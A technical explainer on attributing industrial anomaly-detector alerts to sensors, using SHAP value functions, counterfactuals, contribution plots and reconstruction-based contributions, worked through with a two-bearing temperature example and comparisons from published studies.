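# Explaining anomaly alerts to maintenance engineers with SHAP and counterfactuals

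## What an anomaly alert says and what the engineer must find out

Anomaly detection uses statistics or machine learning to find measurements that depart from a usual pattern. In industry, the measurements are mostly sensor readings (temperatures, pressures, speeds, vibration), and the aim is to catch a developing fault before the machine stops. An anomaly detector models normal operation and gives each new set of readings an anomaly score, which measures how unusual they are. When the score passes a set threshold, the monitoring software alerts a maintenance engineer, who often gets little more than the score.

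Researchers commonly explain an alert in one of two ways. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a family of methods that use a formula from game theory, divides the anomaly score among the sensors. A counterfactual shows slightly different readings that would not have raised the alert. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 102 articles on explaining maintenance models and found that SHAP was by far the most used method.

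An alert differs from the alarms that a plant's control system sounds when a value crosses a fixed limit. The alarm standard ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for a signal that an operator must answer promptly. Using the standard's wording, exida's *when is an alarm not an alarm* defines an alert as notice of an abnormal condition "that requires assessment or action" but not a prompt response from an operator.

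### From normal readings to an alert

Most industrial detectors learn only what normal operation looks like, from data that engineers believe to be mostly free of faults. They are trained this way because plants rarely have enough labelled examples of faults, which are rare, and nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) adds that models trained on known anomalies tend to miss new kinds.

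Justifying that belief takes some work. In *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems*, Bisheh, Moradi and colleagues (2026) started with test data from 502 automatic transmissions at the end of a Ford production line. They dropped incomplete tests and units the plant had already rejected, which left 472. In 85 of those, the pressure at the torque converter outlet unexpectedly stayed roughly constant during the test. The researchers referred these 85 to the company for diagnosis and excluded them too, leaving 387 transmissions to define "normal". If nobody had noticed the flat pressure traces, the detector would probably have learned them as normal.

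The threshold is also a choice. Bisheh and colleagues accepted a false-alarm probability of 0.0027 for each transmission, or about 0.00054 for each of the five test phases they monitored separately. Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, set their threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) uses the average training score plus a multiple of the standard deviation, such as 2.5; a larger multiple means fewer false alarms but more missed faults. Engineers who have labelled faults can tune the threshold on them directly, but *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) points out that this uses up labels where they are already scarce.

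Scarce labels also make it hard to know how good a detector is. In the Ford study's labelled test, the new method caught every faulty unit, while the company's existing model caught 30%. But under the usual definitions, the published accuracy (0.625), recall (1.00) and F1 score (0.769) are consistent only if the method flagged every unit in that test, including the sound ones. An engineer who received those alerts would still have to find out which units were faulty.

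### Two bearing temperatures

The easiest detector to work through by hand treats normal readings as draws from a normal distribution in several dimensions, and measures how far a new reading lies from the centre. Ordinary distance will not do, because sensors vary by different amounts and move together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of readings, μ the list of their normal averages, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each sensor varies and how strongly each pair moves together. Quality engineers have long plotted this quantity under the name Hotelling's T², and the Ford detector uses it as well, after a step that compresses the data.

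Suppose that one machine has two bearing temperature sensors, A and B. Write a and b for their readings, measured in standard deviations from normal, so that 0 is the average and 3 is very hot. The two temperatures usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. Take half the squared Mahalanobis distance as the anomaly score:

score = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.72.

The halving is for convenience, so that the score equals, apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the probability density. In *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) list this negative logarithm among the common anomaly scores. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) study nearly the same arrangement, two correlated sensors with a score of this type.

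Using half the squared distance as the anomaly score also makes the threshold easy to calculate. For two sensors, the squared distance of normal readings follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the share of normal readings that score above any value s is e⁻ˢ. Setting that share to 1% gives a threshold of 4.605. With one reading a minute, a healthy machine would still cross this threshold about 14 times a day.

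Now A reads 0 and B reads 3. The score is 9/0.72 = 12.5, far over the threshold, and normal operation produces a score that high about once in 270,000 readings. B's temperature alone does not account for this, since the same reading would be much less unusual if A were also high. The sensors normally move together, with B averaging 0.8 times A and a standard deviation of only 0.6 around that value. With A at 0, B should be near 0, so a reading of 3 is five of these standard deviations away.

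| A | B | B expected from A | Gap, in units of 0.6 | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 5.0 | 12.5 | yes |
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 7.2 | yes |
| 2.4 | 3 | 1.92 | 1.8 | 4.5 | no |
| 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 5.0 | yes |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.2 | −4.5 | 11.25 | yes |

When both sensors read 3, the score rises slightly above the threshold again, because two very hot bearings are uncommon even if their temperatures agree. In the last row, each reading is ordinary on its own, but the pair is nearly as unusual as the original alert. Separate limits on each sensor would miss it. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* describes a real data set in which two of 20 groups of measurements fall within the limits for each variable but outside the joint limit.

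The formula treats A and B alike, so A = 3 with B = 0 would also score 12.5. An engineer who sees only the score cannot tell which bearing is reading hot.

### Three other detectors

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which normal readings vary most and describes each reading by its position along them. For A and B, one direction is enough, the one in which both temperatures rise together. Reconstructing a reading from that position loses any variation in other directions. The reconstruction error measures this loss as the sum of squared differences across the sensors. The alert readings (0, 3) are reconstructed as (1.5, 1.5), an error of 2.25 on each sensor and 4.5 in total. Two hot bearings at (3, 3) are reconstructed with no error, which is why PCA monitoring normally pairs the reconstruction error with a T² computed along the retained directions. *Optimising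 Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) treats the two as complementary.

A receives half of that error even though it reads exactly its average. Takeishi (2019) warns in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* that a large error on one sensor may come from abnormal behaviour in another.

An autoencoder does the same job with a neural network. The network compresses the readings through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs them, so it can capture curved relationships that PCA misses. Engineers train it on healthy data only, as in the helicopter-engine study *Assesing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance* (2026), so it reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. Many versions take readings from a period of time instead of a single moment. The score in *Early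 Fault Detection on CMAPSS*, for example, is the squared error averaged over every sensor and time step in a sliding window. That average can also be split by sensor, and Takeishi's warning applies equally to it.

The isolation forest detects anomalies by separating readings from one another rather than reconstructing them. *Anomaly detection using isolation* (Liu, 2017) starts from the idea that anomalies are few and different, which makes them easy to separate. The algorithm picks a sensor at random, cuts the data at a random value between that sensor's lowest and highest readings, and repeats this on each side until every reading stands alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. The forest consists of many such trees, each built from a random sample of the data. If h is the average number of cuts that lead to a reading, and c is the average expected for a sample of that size, the score is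 2^(−h/c), so a reading that a few cuts can isolate scores close to 1.

Each cut uses only one sensor, so the cuts run horizontally or vertically, while the normal readings of A and B fill a slanted ellipse. Szalai and Horváth call the resulting distortions axis-parallel artefacts. A pair like (1.5, −1.5), whose values are unusual only in combination, can be harder for the forest to detect. The score also isn't broken down by sensor, which is one reason to use a general method such as SHAP.

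None of these detectors is obsolete. Wen and Chen compared several on simulated jet engines, treating the last 30 cycles before failure as the state to detect. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a late window of data above an earlier one. A small autoencoder scored 0.957 and an isolation forest 0.952. A much larger model, pretrained on other time series and used without further training, scored 0.731. Fine-tuning might close that gap, but they did not test it.

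### Three questions behind one alert

The engineer who opens the alert on bearing B wants to know why the model gave a high score, which component is at fault, and what to do. These questions require different evidence, and software that helps the engineer answer one well may not help with the others.

Why the score is high is a question about the detector, and the readings, the model and its training data, all of which are on the computer, are enough to answer it. The bearing alert's score is high because B is at 3 while A is at 0, a combination that almost never occurs in normal operation.

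The engineer must find out which component of the machine is at fault. In *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) place several steps between an anomaly and a diagnosis: deciding whether the deviation is a fault at all, locating the fault, and estimating its severity. Unusual loads or weather can produce anomalies in sound equipment, and different faults can produce similar symptoms. For example, at least two quite different faults could give A = 0 and B = 3. If the engineer picks the wrong one, the crew replaces a healthy part and the faulty part still fails.

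Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, describe a ventilation unit whose temperature sensor was failing intermittently, which caused the measured airflow to run well above its target. An explanation that named airflow would correctly describe the strange readings, but a technician who replaced the airflow sensor because of it would not fix the problem. The 85 Ford transmissions are a milder case. Anyone could see which signal was odd, but the company still had to find out whether the units were defective.

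Even an engineer who is certain of the diagnosis must decide whether to stop the machine tonight or inspect it next month, and that decision depends on factors no sensor measures. Pashami and colleagues give the example of a wind turbine, where a repair has to fit around spare parts, transport, available staff and weather calm enough for work at height. They argue that the value of a maintenance system depends much less on the accuracy of its alerts than on whether people take the right action in response.

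Takeishi and Kawahara doubt that even a better explanation method could locate a fault using the detector alone. They think rigorous localisation requires a physical or causal model of the system, which most plants do not have, so they explain the anomaly score instead, which is easier. Other researchers try to build some of the missing structure into the detector. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) uses a neural network that represents the influences between sensors, and looks for influences that have broken down rather than sensors with unusual readings. The framework has not yet been validated on real industrial systems.

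### Describing and judging an explanation

An attribution divides the anomaly score among the sensors. Sipple and Youssef require the shares to add up to the difference in score between the actual readings and some normal reference readings. For the bearing alert, the shares for A and B must together equal the rise to 12.5, but the requirement doesn't determine how much of that rise to assign to each.

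A counterfactual is a changed version of the readings, close to the real ones, that the detector would classify as normal. It answers the question "why this, and not that?" Sipple and Youssef cite social science research which found that people understand explanations better in this contrastive form.

Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation describes what the detector computed, so testing it requires only access to the detector. Localisation means identifying the sensor or component that is physically at fault. To test it, people need information from outside the detector, such as an inspection report or knowledge of a fault that researchers introduced on purpose.

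An explanation can describe the detector's behavior accurately without identifying the faulty part, and vice versa. The explanation that attributes the alert to airflow in the ventilation unit may be perfectly faithful to the detector, but it points to the wrong part. A fixed note naming sensor B as the cause of every alert would be correct whenever sensor B had failed, but it would not describe anything the detector did.

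## Calculating SHAP values for an alert

The bearing alert scored 12.5, which is 11.5 above the average of 1 for normal readings. SHAP divides this difference between sensors A and B using the Shapley value, a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Applying the formula to a detector requires deciding what the score would be if some of the sensor readings were unknown. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and for the bearing alert, one attributes almost a third of the difference to A while another attributes a slightly negative amount to it.

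### The formula

Shapley's setting is a game in which players form coalitions. Here the players are sensors, and a coalition is a set of sensors whose readings are known. The value function v gives the score for each coalition. The Shapley value of sensor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of sensors and the sum (Σ) covers every set S that leaves out sensor i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of sensors in S, and S ∪ {i} is the same set with i added. The second bracket is therefore the change in score when i's reading becomes known to someone who already knows the readings in S.

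The first bracket is a weight. (The exclamation mark multiplies a number by every whole number below it, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! counts as 1.) Suppose the readings come in one at a time, in random order. The weight is the probability that the sensors in S, and no others, come in before i. The Shapley value is then the average change in score at the moment i's reading arrives. Two sensors can arrive in only two orders, so

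φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)],

and likewise for B.

The sensors' shares always add up to the value with every sensor known minus the value with none known. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list three further properties. Two sensors that change every coalition's value equally get equal shares, a sensor that never changes the value gets a share of zero, and when two value functions are added together, each sensor's shares add up too. Other formulas can have any two of these properties, but only the Shapley value has all three. A sensor's share can be negative if its reading mostly lowers the score.

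### Choosing which number to explain

SHAP can explain any number a detector produces. The simplest is the yes/no decision to raise an alert, coded as 1 or 0, but this loses information about how anomalous the readings are. Readings that score 5 and readings that score 12.5 both count as 1, so the SHAP values for a marginal alert and an extreme one have the same total.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one for Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all yes/no values. An input is relevant if it appears in at least one rule that explains the output without unnecessary conditions. The proof doesn't directly cover the bearings, because temperatures aren't yes/no values, but it is another reason to prefer a continuous score.

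For a detector based on a probability distribution, SHAP can explain either the density or its logarithm. The density of the alert readings is about four millionths of the peak, and even readings with a score of 7.2 have less than a thousandth of the peak density, so nearly all anomalies look alike on this scale. The negative logarithm distinguishes them. The bearing score differs from the exact negative log density by a constant, but this does not affect the SHAP values because SHAP only uses differences between scores.

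The reconstruction error of PCA or an autoencoder is another common choice, and using it can change the SHAP values considerably, as the bearing example below shows.

### Two answers for one alert

A detector needs a reading from every sensor, so the usual way to score a subset of sensors is to fill in the others with many plausible readings and average the resulting scores. Training a separate detector for every subset would avoid the need to fill in readings, but Takeishi and Kawahara point out that this usually takes too much computation and that the outputs would be hard to compare.

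The conditional value function fills in the unknown sensor values using their correlation with the known sensors. If B reads 3, then A is probably high too, so the filled-in values of A centre on 2.4. The interventional value function ignores the correlation and draws A from its whole normal range, as if someone had set B to 3 by hand. Names for the interventional version vary between papers. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls it "marginal", while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) calls it the "random baseline" and uses "interventional" for a version that follows the causal structure of the data.

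When only A is known and its value is 0, the score is b²/0.72. The conditional version lets b vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so b² averages 0.36 and the score averages 0.5. The interventional version uses a standard deviation of 1, so the score averages 1/0.72 ≈ 1.39.

When only B is known and equals 3, the conditional version gives an average score of 5.0. The score at A = 2.4 is 4.5, and the spread of A around that value adds 0.5. In the interventional version, A varies around 0, and the average score is (1 + 9)/0.72 = 13.89.

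| Sensors known | Conditional value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A = 0 | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| B = 3 | 5.00 | 13.89 |
| A = 0 and B = 3 | 12.50 | 12.50 |

Putting the conditional values into the formula gives

Suppose an alert's anomaly score depends on two features, A and B. The model's expected score is 1 when neither feature is known, 0.5 when only A is known, 5 when only B is known, and 12.5 when both are known. Each feature's SHAP value is the change in score from adding it, averaged over the two orders in which the features can be added. The value for A is ½ (0.5 − 1) + ½ (12.5 − 5) = 3.5, and the value for B is ½ (5 − 1) + ½ (12.5 − 0.5) = 8.0.

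The interventional values give

A = ½ (1.39 − 1) + ½ (12.5 − 13.89) = −0.5
B = ½ (13.89 − 1) + ½ (12.5 − 1.39) = 12.0.

Both pairs add up to 11.5, but they differ in how they treat A's reading when it is added second. Someone who knows how the bearings behave but has seen only B's reading of 3 would guess that both are hot and expect a score of about 5. Finding A at its average rules this out and adds 7.5. The interventional version compares A = 0 with all of A's ordinary readings. Many of those would give a higher score with B = 3 (A = −1 would give 20.6, for example), so A = 0 slightly lowers the expected score.

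SHAP can also explain the reconstruction error of the PCA detector from the previous section. The error is 4.5 for the alert and averages 0.2 for normal readings, so the SHAP values divide the difference of 4.3 between A and B. The conditional shares are nearly even, at 2.06 for A and 2.24 for B, whereas B had 70% of the total when the score was the log density. PCA's error depends only on the gap between the two temperatures, so it hardly matters which one is far from its average. The interventional shares are −0.1 for A and 4.4 for B.

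### The dispute over the two versions

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the interventional version is correct. Its simplest example is a function with two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and always agree in the data. The function's output is a copy of the first input. When both inputs are 1, the output is ½ above its average. The conditional version attributes ¼ to each input, although the function never uses the second, while the interventional version attributes the whole ½ to the first.

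The wider argument is that, inside the computer, the inputs cause the output, and changing one input leaves the others as they were. How the real bearings affect each other is irrelevant to how the program turns numbers into a score. So to find out what an input does, one should set it and let the others vary as they normally would, which is what the interventional version of SHAP does.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, agree that the conditional version can credit unused inputs. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but the conditional version still gave those seven non-zero shares. The Shapley formula gives a sensor a zero share if it never changes v. With conditional filling, a sensor that the detector ignores can still change v, because its reading carries information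 about the other sensors.

They also describe a problem that particularly affects sensor data. The most direct way to condition on B = 3.00 is to average over past readings in which B was exactly 3.00. Continuous measurements rarely repeat, so the only match may be the alert itself, and every sensor would then get the same share, which is 5.75 each for the bearings. Accepting near matches avoids this, but the result then depends on how close a match must be, and they found no clear rule for deciding that.

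Sundararajan and Najmi's larger complaint is that people justify SHAP by saying the Shapley value is unique. It is unique only once the value function is fixed, and the choice among the many possible functions largely determines the result. They prefer to fill in unknown sensor readings from a single reference point, a method they call Baseline Shapley.

The average of normal operation is an obvious reference. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, used it for the same type of detector as the bearing example, and found that the Shapley values then have a short formula. In the notation of the previous section, with ωⱼₖ for the entries of Σ⁻¹, sensor k's share of the squared distance is

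(xₖ − μₖ) × Σⱼ ωⱼₖ (xⱼ − μⱼ),

where the second Σ is a sum over all sensors j. Nobody has to go through the coalitions at all. Halving the result to match the bearing score gives A exactly 0 and B 12.5. The first factor also means that a sensor at its average can never get any blame, however badly its reading fits with the others.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* shows that using zero as the reference reading for every unknown input can produce odd results, because zero is often arbitrary, as it is for a temperature in Celsius. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) favours the average output as the starting point because any single reference can be arbitrary.

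Kumar and colleagues think that both versions have serious flaws and call the choice a "catch-22". They object to the conditional version partly because it requires a model of how every subset of sensors relates to the rest. They also show that its answer depends on which inputs count as players. Suppose bearing B has a second probe, C, that always reads the same as the first and that the detector doesn't use. The machine and the score are unchanged, but the conditional shares become 4.83 for A and 3.33 each for B and C, which moves A to the top of the list. Duplicate sensors are common on critical machines, so this could easily happen in a plant. The interventional shares would stay at −0.5 and 12.0, with zero for C.

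The interventional version has the opposite weakness because it runs the detector on combinations of values that never occur. This is harmless for the bearings, where the score formula gives sensible results for any input. But an autoencoder's output far from its training data may be close to arbitrary, and SHAP still includes it in the average. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack that exploits this with models that discriminate illegally on realistic data but not on the unrealistic combinations that SHAP software tests, so the explanations show no sign of discrimination.

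Janzing and colleagues seem right about the narrow question of how the program responds to its inputs, but their answer is less useful when an alert comes from a combination of readings. If A had read 2.4 instead of 0, the score would have been 4.5 and there would have been no alert. A's interventional share would still have been −0.5, while B's would have dropped from 12.0 to 4.0 even though B's reading was the same. An engineer who saw only the interventional shares could not tell that A's reading made the difference.

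So neither version is a safe default, and an explanation should at least state which one it uses. This can be difficult because the software has not always matched its description. According to Kumar and colleagues, the popular method KernelSHAP was defined with the conditional version but estimates the interventional one. Janzing and colleagues consider this mismatch fortunate and warn against "improving" the method. Other work, such as *cc-Shapley* (2026), uses causal knowledge about the inputs instead.

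### Methods designed for anomaly detectors

Takeishi and Kawahara object to both kinds of averaging when the output is an anomaly score. A fixed reference ignores the known readings, and a conditional distribution learned from normal data is unreliable for the abnormal readings in an alert. Their value function, which they call the characteristic function, instead takes the lowest score the detector can give when the known sensors stay fixed and the unknown ones vary within a neighbourhood of their actual readings. A coalition's value is therefore the part of the score that its sensors account for by themselves, even when the other sensors take the most favourable values in that neighbourhood.

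This calculation for the bearings ignores the neighbourhood limit. With nothing known, the lowest possible score is 0. If A is known to be 0, B can also be 0, so the lowest score is still 0. If B is known to be 3, the lowest score is 4.5, which occurs when A is 2.4. The shares are therefore 4.0 for A and 8.5 for B, each half a point above the conditional answer.

For a complicated detector, finding the lowest score for every coalition would take too long, so they make two approximations. First, they replace the neighbourhood with a penalty for moving far from the actual readings. The penalty divides by the square of each reading, so it would need a small change for a sensor like A that reads exactly 0. Second, they run the optimisation only for the empty coalition and for each sensor alone, and average those solutions to fill in the larger coalitions. This takes one optimisation per sensor,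 plus one for the empty coalition, but it can change the results. Even without the penalty, it changes the bearing shares to 3.0 and 9.5.

The researchers altered one input of a normal record and checked how high each method ranked that input. Their method beat KernelSHAP in 22 of 24 combinations of data set and detector. The data were mostly medical, with one set from computer networks, so the result is indirect evidence of how the methods would compare on plant data.

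Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, explain the inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed worst, rather than dividing up the total reconstruction error. They pick out these inputs, then use KernelSHAP to explain the reconstructed value of each one in terms of the other inputs. They call an input "contributing" if it pushed the reconstruction away from the true reading and "offsetting" if it pulled the reconstruction back. The result is a table with one row for each badly reconstructed input.

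This works well on the PCA version of the bearing alert. PCA reconstructs both temperatures as 1.5, so A and B have equal errors. A's reconstruction is the average of the two readings, and B's reading of 3 raised it from 0 to 1.5, so B is the input that contributes in A's row. In B's row, A contributes nothing because its reading of 0 is its average. The table therefore suggests that A's error came from B, which the errors alone couldn't show. But the rows explain reconstructed temperatures, so they don't add up to the anomaly score, and an alert with ten badly reconstructed sensors would give the engineer ten rows to read.

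### Background data from the right operating mode

Software draws the filled-in values from background data, a sample of past readings. This sample defines what counts as normal in the explanation, and a machine with several operating modes has more than one set of normal readings.

Suppose that the readings from bearings A and B both average 0 at low load and 3 at high load, and that the detector has learned both modes but raises an alert at A = 0 and B = 3. With a single background reading from low load, (0, 0), replacing B's reading with 0 ends the alert and replacing A's changes nothing, so the alert is attributed entirely to B. With a background reading from high load, (3, 3), it is attributed entirely to A. Interventional shares are averages over the individual background readings, so a background sample drawn equally from both modes would give A and B half each, which would be wrong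 in either mode.

Sipple and Youssef make the same point about an anomaly that is equally far from two modes. Their method is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the detector's sensitivity to each sensor along a straight line between the anomaly and a normal reading. They choose the nearest normal reading because it gives the simplest explanation. To include rare modes, they take readings that the detector scores as clearly normal, group them by similarity, and pick up to a fixed number from each group. In data from 36 ventilation units, a sample chosen this way was less than half the size of an ordinary one and covered the normal readings much better.

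Takeishi and Kawahara's test gives some support for using nearby readings with SHAP too. In 20 of 24 cases, KernelSHAP ranked the altered input higher when the background was the eight training records nearest to the anomaly than when it was eight cluster centres from the whole training set. But the nearest records may come from the wrong operating mode if a faulty sensor has pushed the readings towards it. If the plant records load or speed, choosing background records that match the anomaly on those signals seems safer.

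### Approximating the sum

Thirty sensors form about 1.07 billion coalitions, and calculating SHAP values exactly requires running the detector on each coalition once per background reading. Most SHAP calculations are therefore approximations.

KernelSHAP works with any detector. It evaluates a sample of coalitions and then fits a linear model that predicts each coalition's value from which sensors were known. The fit gives a coalition of size s the weight

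(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. If the fit uses every coalition, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, as Janzing and colleagues explain. The weights are very uneven. Out of 30 sensors, a coalition of one has a weight of 1/30, and a coalition of 15 has less than a billionth. The standard software samples 2,048 coalitions plus two for each input, or 2,108 for 30 sensors. With 100 background readings, that comes to 210,800 runs of the detector for one alert.

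TreeSHAP is much faster but only works for models made of decision trees, such as isolation forests. It uses the structure of the trees to calculate the values without sampling coalitions. Kumar and colleagues list both a conditional and an interventional form, so the name "TreeSHAP" doesn't show which one was used. For an isolation forest, TreeSHAP explains the average number of cuts, because it needs a quantity that adds up across trees. That number is low for an anomaly, so a sensor that helped to cause the alert gets a negative value unless the software reverses the sign.

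### Explaining a window of readings

A window of 60 time steps from 30 sensors has 1,800 inputs. For a window this size, KernelSHAP samples 5,648 coalitions by default, about three per input. Even an exact calculation would produce 1,800 SHAP values, far more than an engineer can use.

People usually add up the SHAP values of each sensor's readings after calculating them. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) instead groups the readings before the calculation. All the readings in a group become known or unknown together, so the group counts as one player. In the example, grouping by sensor gives 30 players and grouping by time step gives 60. Engineers can also group all the sensors in one part of the plant.

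The two approaches give different answers. With the duplicate probe, adding the conditional shares of B and C afterwards gives 6.67. Treating B and C as one player gives them 8.0 together and A 3.5, the same as without the second probe.

Franco de la Peña and colleagues tested this on a small working water treatment plant, using recordings of deliberate cyberattacks. Each window held ten seconds of data, or 690 inputs from 44 sensors and actuators. Of the 21 attacks the detector caught, ShaTS gave the highest share to an attacked device in 14, while KernelSHAP, with its shares added up afterwards, did so in 6. ShaTS gave the highest share to the part of the plant under attack in 19 cases, and KernelSHAP in 8. When they grouped the inputs by time step, the shares also showed more clearly when an attack began or ended.

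Part of that gap may have little to do with grouping. KernelSHAP estimated 690 values from 3,428 coalitions, while ShaTS used up to 880 coalitions for each of its 44 groups, so KernelSHAP's estimates were probably noisier. The detector was also a classifier trained on labelled attacks, and 12.1% of the background data came from attacks. The shares therefore compared each alert with a baseline that included attacks, which would be unusual for most maintenance work.

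The claim that ShaTS saves time is easier to accept. In tests with windows of 2 to 60 steps, it took about the same time throughout because the number of groups stayed at 44. KernelSHAP slowed down as the windows got longer and soon took more than a second per window, too slow for a plant that records data every second.

### Faster methods that give up the Shapley value

AcME-AD, another method that works with any detector, varies one sensor's reading at a time across its range in the data while holding the others fixed. It combines four results into an importance score for each sensor: how much the anomaly score varies (30% by default), whether the alert disappears (30%), how far the reading has to move for that to happen (20%), and how the original anomaly score compares with the lowest one found (20%). These importance scores rank the sensors but don't add up to the anomaly score.

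Zaccaria, Masiero and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Efficient and Flexible Interpretability of Data-driven Anomaly Detection in Industrial Processes*, timed AcME-AD and KernelSHAP on data from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 variables. AcME-AD took 3.03 seconds to produce one explanation, while KernelSHAP took 30 seconds with 5% of the data as background and 656 seconds with half of it. AcME-AD's advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows. On data from a packaging machine with 162 inputs, it took 18.6 seconds, while KernelSHAP took 16.5 seconds with a quarter of the data as background and 65.6 seconds with all of it.

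Changing one sensor at a time can miss combinations of changes that would end an alert, and taking large steps can miss single changes that would. In the bearing alert, moving B anywhere between −1.8 and 1.8 ends the alert, but moving A ends it only if the new value is between about 2.1 and 2.7, roughly the 98.3rd to the 99.6th percentile of A's normal readings. A search that tried every tenth percentile would skip that range and find no value of A that ends the alert.

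ExIFFI is faster still, but it only explains the Extended Isolation Forest, a version of the isolation forest whose slanted cuts suit correlated sensors better. For each cut leading to the alert readings, ExIFFI credits each sensor according to how much the direction of the cut depends on it, and gives more credit when few other readings are left on the same side. It sums these credits over all the trees and corrects for sensors that the cuts used more often. Because it ignores the sign of each sensor's role in a cut, the result doesn't show whether a reading was too high or too low.

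*Towards Transparent and Efficient Anomaly Detection in Industrial Processes through ExIFFI* (Frizzo, Borsatti and colleagues, 2024) measures how long one explanation takes on the Tennessee Eastman data. DIFFI is a method similar to ExIFFI for the ordinary isolation forest.

| Method | Works with | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ExIFFI | Extended Isolation Forest | 0.016 |
| DIFFI | isolation forest | 0.082 |
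| AcME-AD | any detector | 3.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 2% of data as background | any detector | 112.42 |

Some of ExIFFI's speed advantage comes from its implementation, since its developers wrote the slowest parts in C. Whether the speed difference matters depends on the plant. Frizzo and colleagues mention packaging machines that can raise four alarms a minute, and KernelSHAP took 139 seconds for one explanation on that data, so it would quickly fall behind. A bearing that wears out over several weeks leaves plenty of time for a two-minute calculation, so the value function and background data matter much more than speed in that case.

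## Testing whether an attribution points to the faulty sensor

A faithfulness test changes some readings and checks whether the anomaly score moves as the attribution implies. A localisation test checks whether the attribution ranks the faulty sensor first. Several published comparisons used only one of these tests, although a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Contribution plots and smearing

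Process engineers were using contribution plots long before SHAP. These bar charts show how much each sensor adds to the anomaly score. In *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (2013), Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues called them by far the most popular way to look for the cause of an alarm in their field, because they are easy to implement and need no examples of past faults. In the simplest version, each bar is one sensor's reconstruction error, which many dashboards now show for autoencoders.

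For the bearing alert, these bars don't show which sensor is faulty, because PCA reconstructs both temperatures as 1.5 and so gives A and B equal errors. PCA computes both values from a single position along the temperatures' shared direction. B's high reading moves that position, which raises A's reconstructed temperature by half of B's rise. Process engineers call it "smearing" when a faulty sensor increases the error attributed to a healthy one. An autoencoder can smear in the same way.

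Van den Kerkhof and colleagues found that the formulas for three kinds of contribution each contain a weighted sum of all the sensors' readings. The weights depend on how many components the PCA model keeps. They tend to be larger between correlated sensors, so smearing is usually worst among the sensors an engineer would most like to tell apart.

A healthy sensor can receive a larger share of the error than the faulty one. *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (Alcala and Qin, 2008) describes a case with three sensors in which PCA leaves out one direction. Suppose the sensors' weights in that direction are 0.8, 0.33 and 0.5, and the third sensor fails while the others stay at their averages. Each sensor's share of the error is the square of its weight, so the first sensor gets 64% and the faulty one 25%. A larger fault increases every sensor's contribution in the same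 proportion, so waiting for the fault to grow won't change the ranking.

### What reconstruction-based contributions guarantee

Alcala and Qin proposed a different bar. A sensor's reconstruction-based contribution is the amount by which the score would fall if that sensor's reading changed to whatever value makes the score lowest. For a score of the form xᵀMx, it equals

(Mx)ᵢ² / Mᵢᵢ,

where (Mx)ᵢ is entry i of the vector Mx and Mᵢᵢ is the matching diagonal entry of M. They proved that if one sensor is faulty and every other sensor reads exactly its average, no healthy sensor can have a larger contribution than the faulty one.

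The proof allows ties, and the bearing alert produces one. Lowering B to 0 removes the whole PCA error of 4.5, and so does raising A to 3, so both contributions are 4.5. Ties like this occur whenever PCA leaves out only one direction, because changing any sensor with some weight in that direction can cancel the error. In the three-sensor case above, all three bars would be equal.

A score that covers every direction, such as the Mahalanobis score, breaks the tie between A and B. The best change to A (raising it to 2.4) lowers the score from 12.5 to 4.5, while the best change to B lowers it to 0.

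| Contribution to the bearing alert | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of each sensor | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Partial decomposition of the PCA error | 0 | 4.5 |
| Reconstruction-based, PCA error | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Reconstruction-based, Mahalanobis score | 8.0 | 12.5 |

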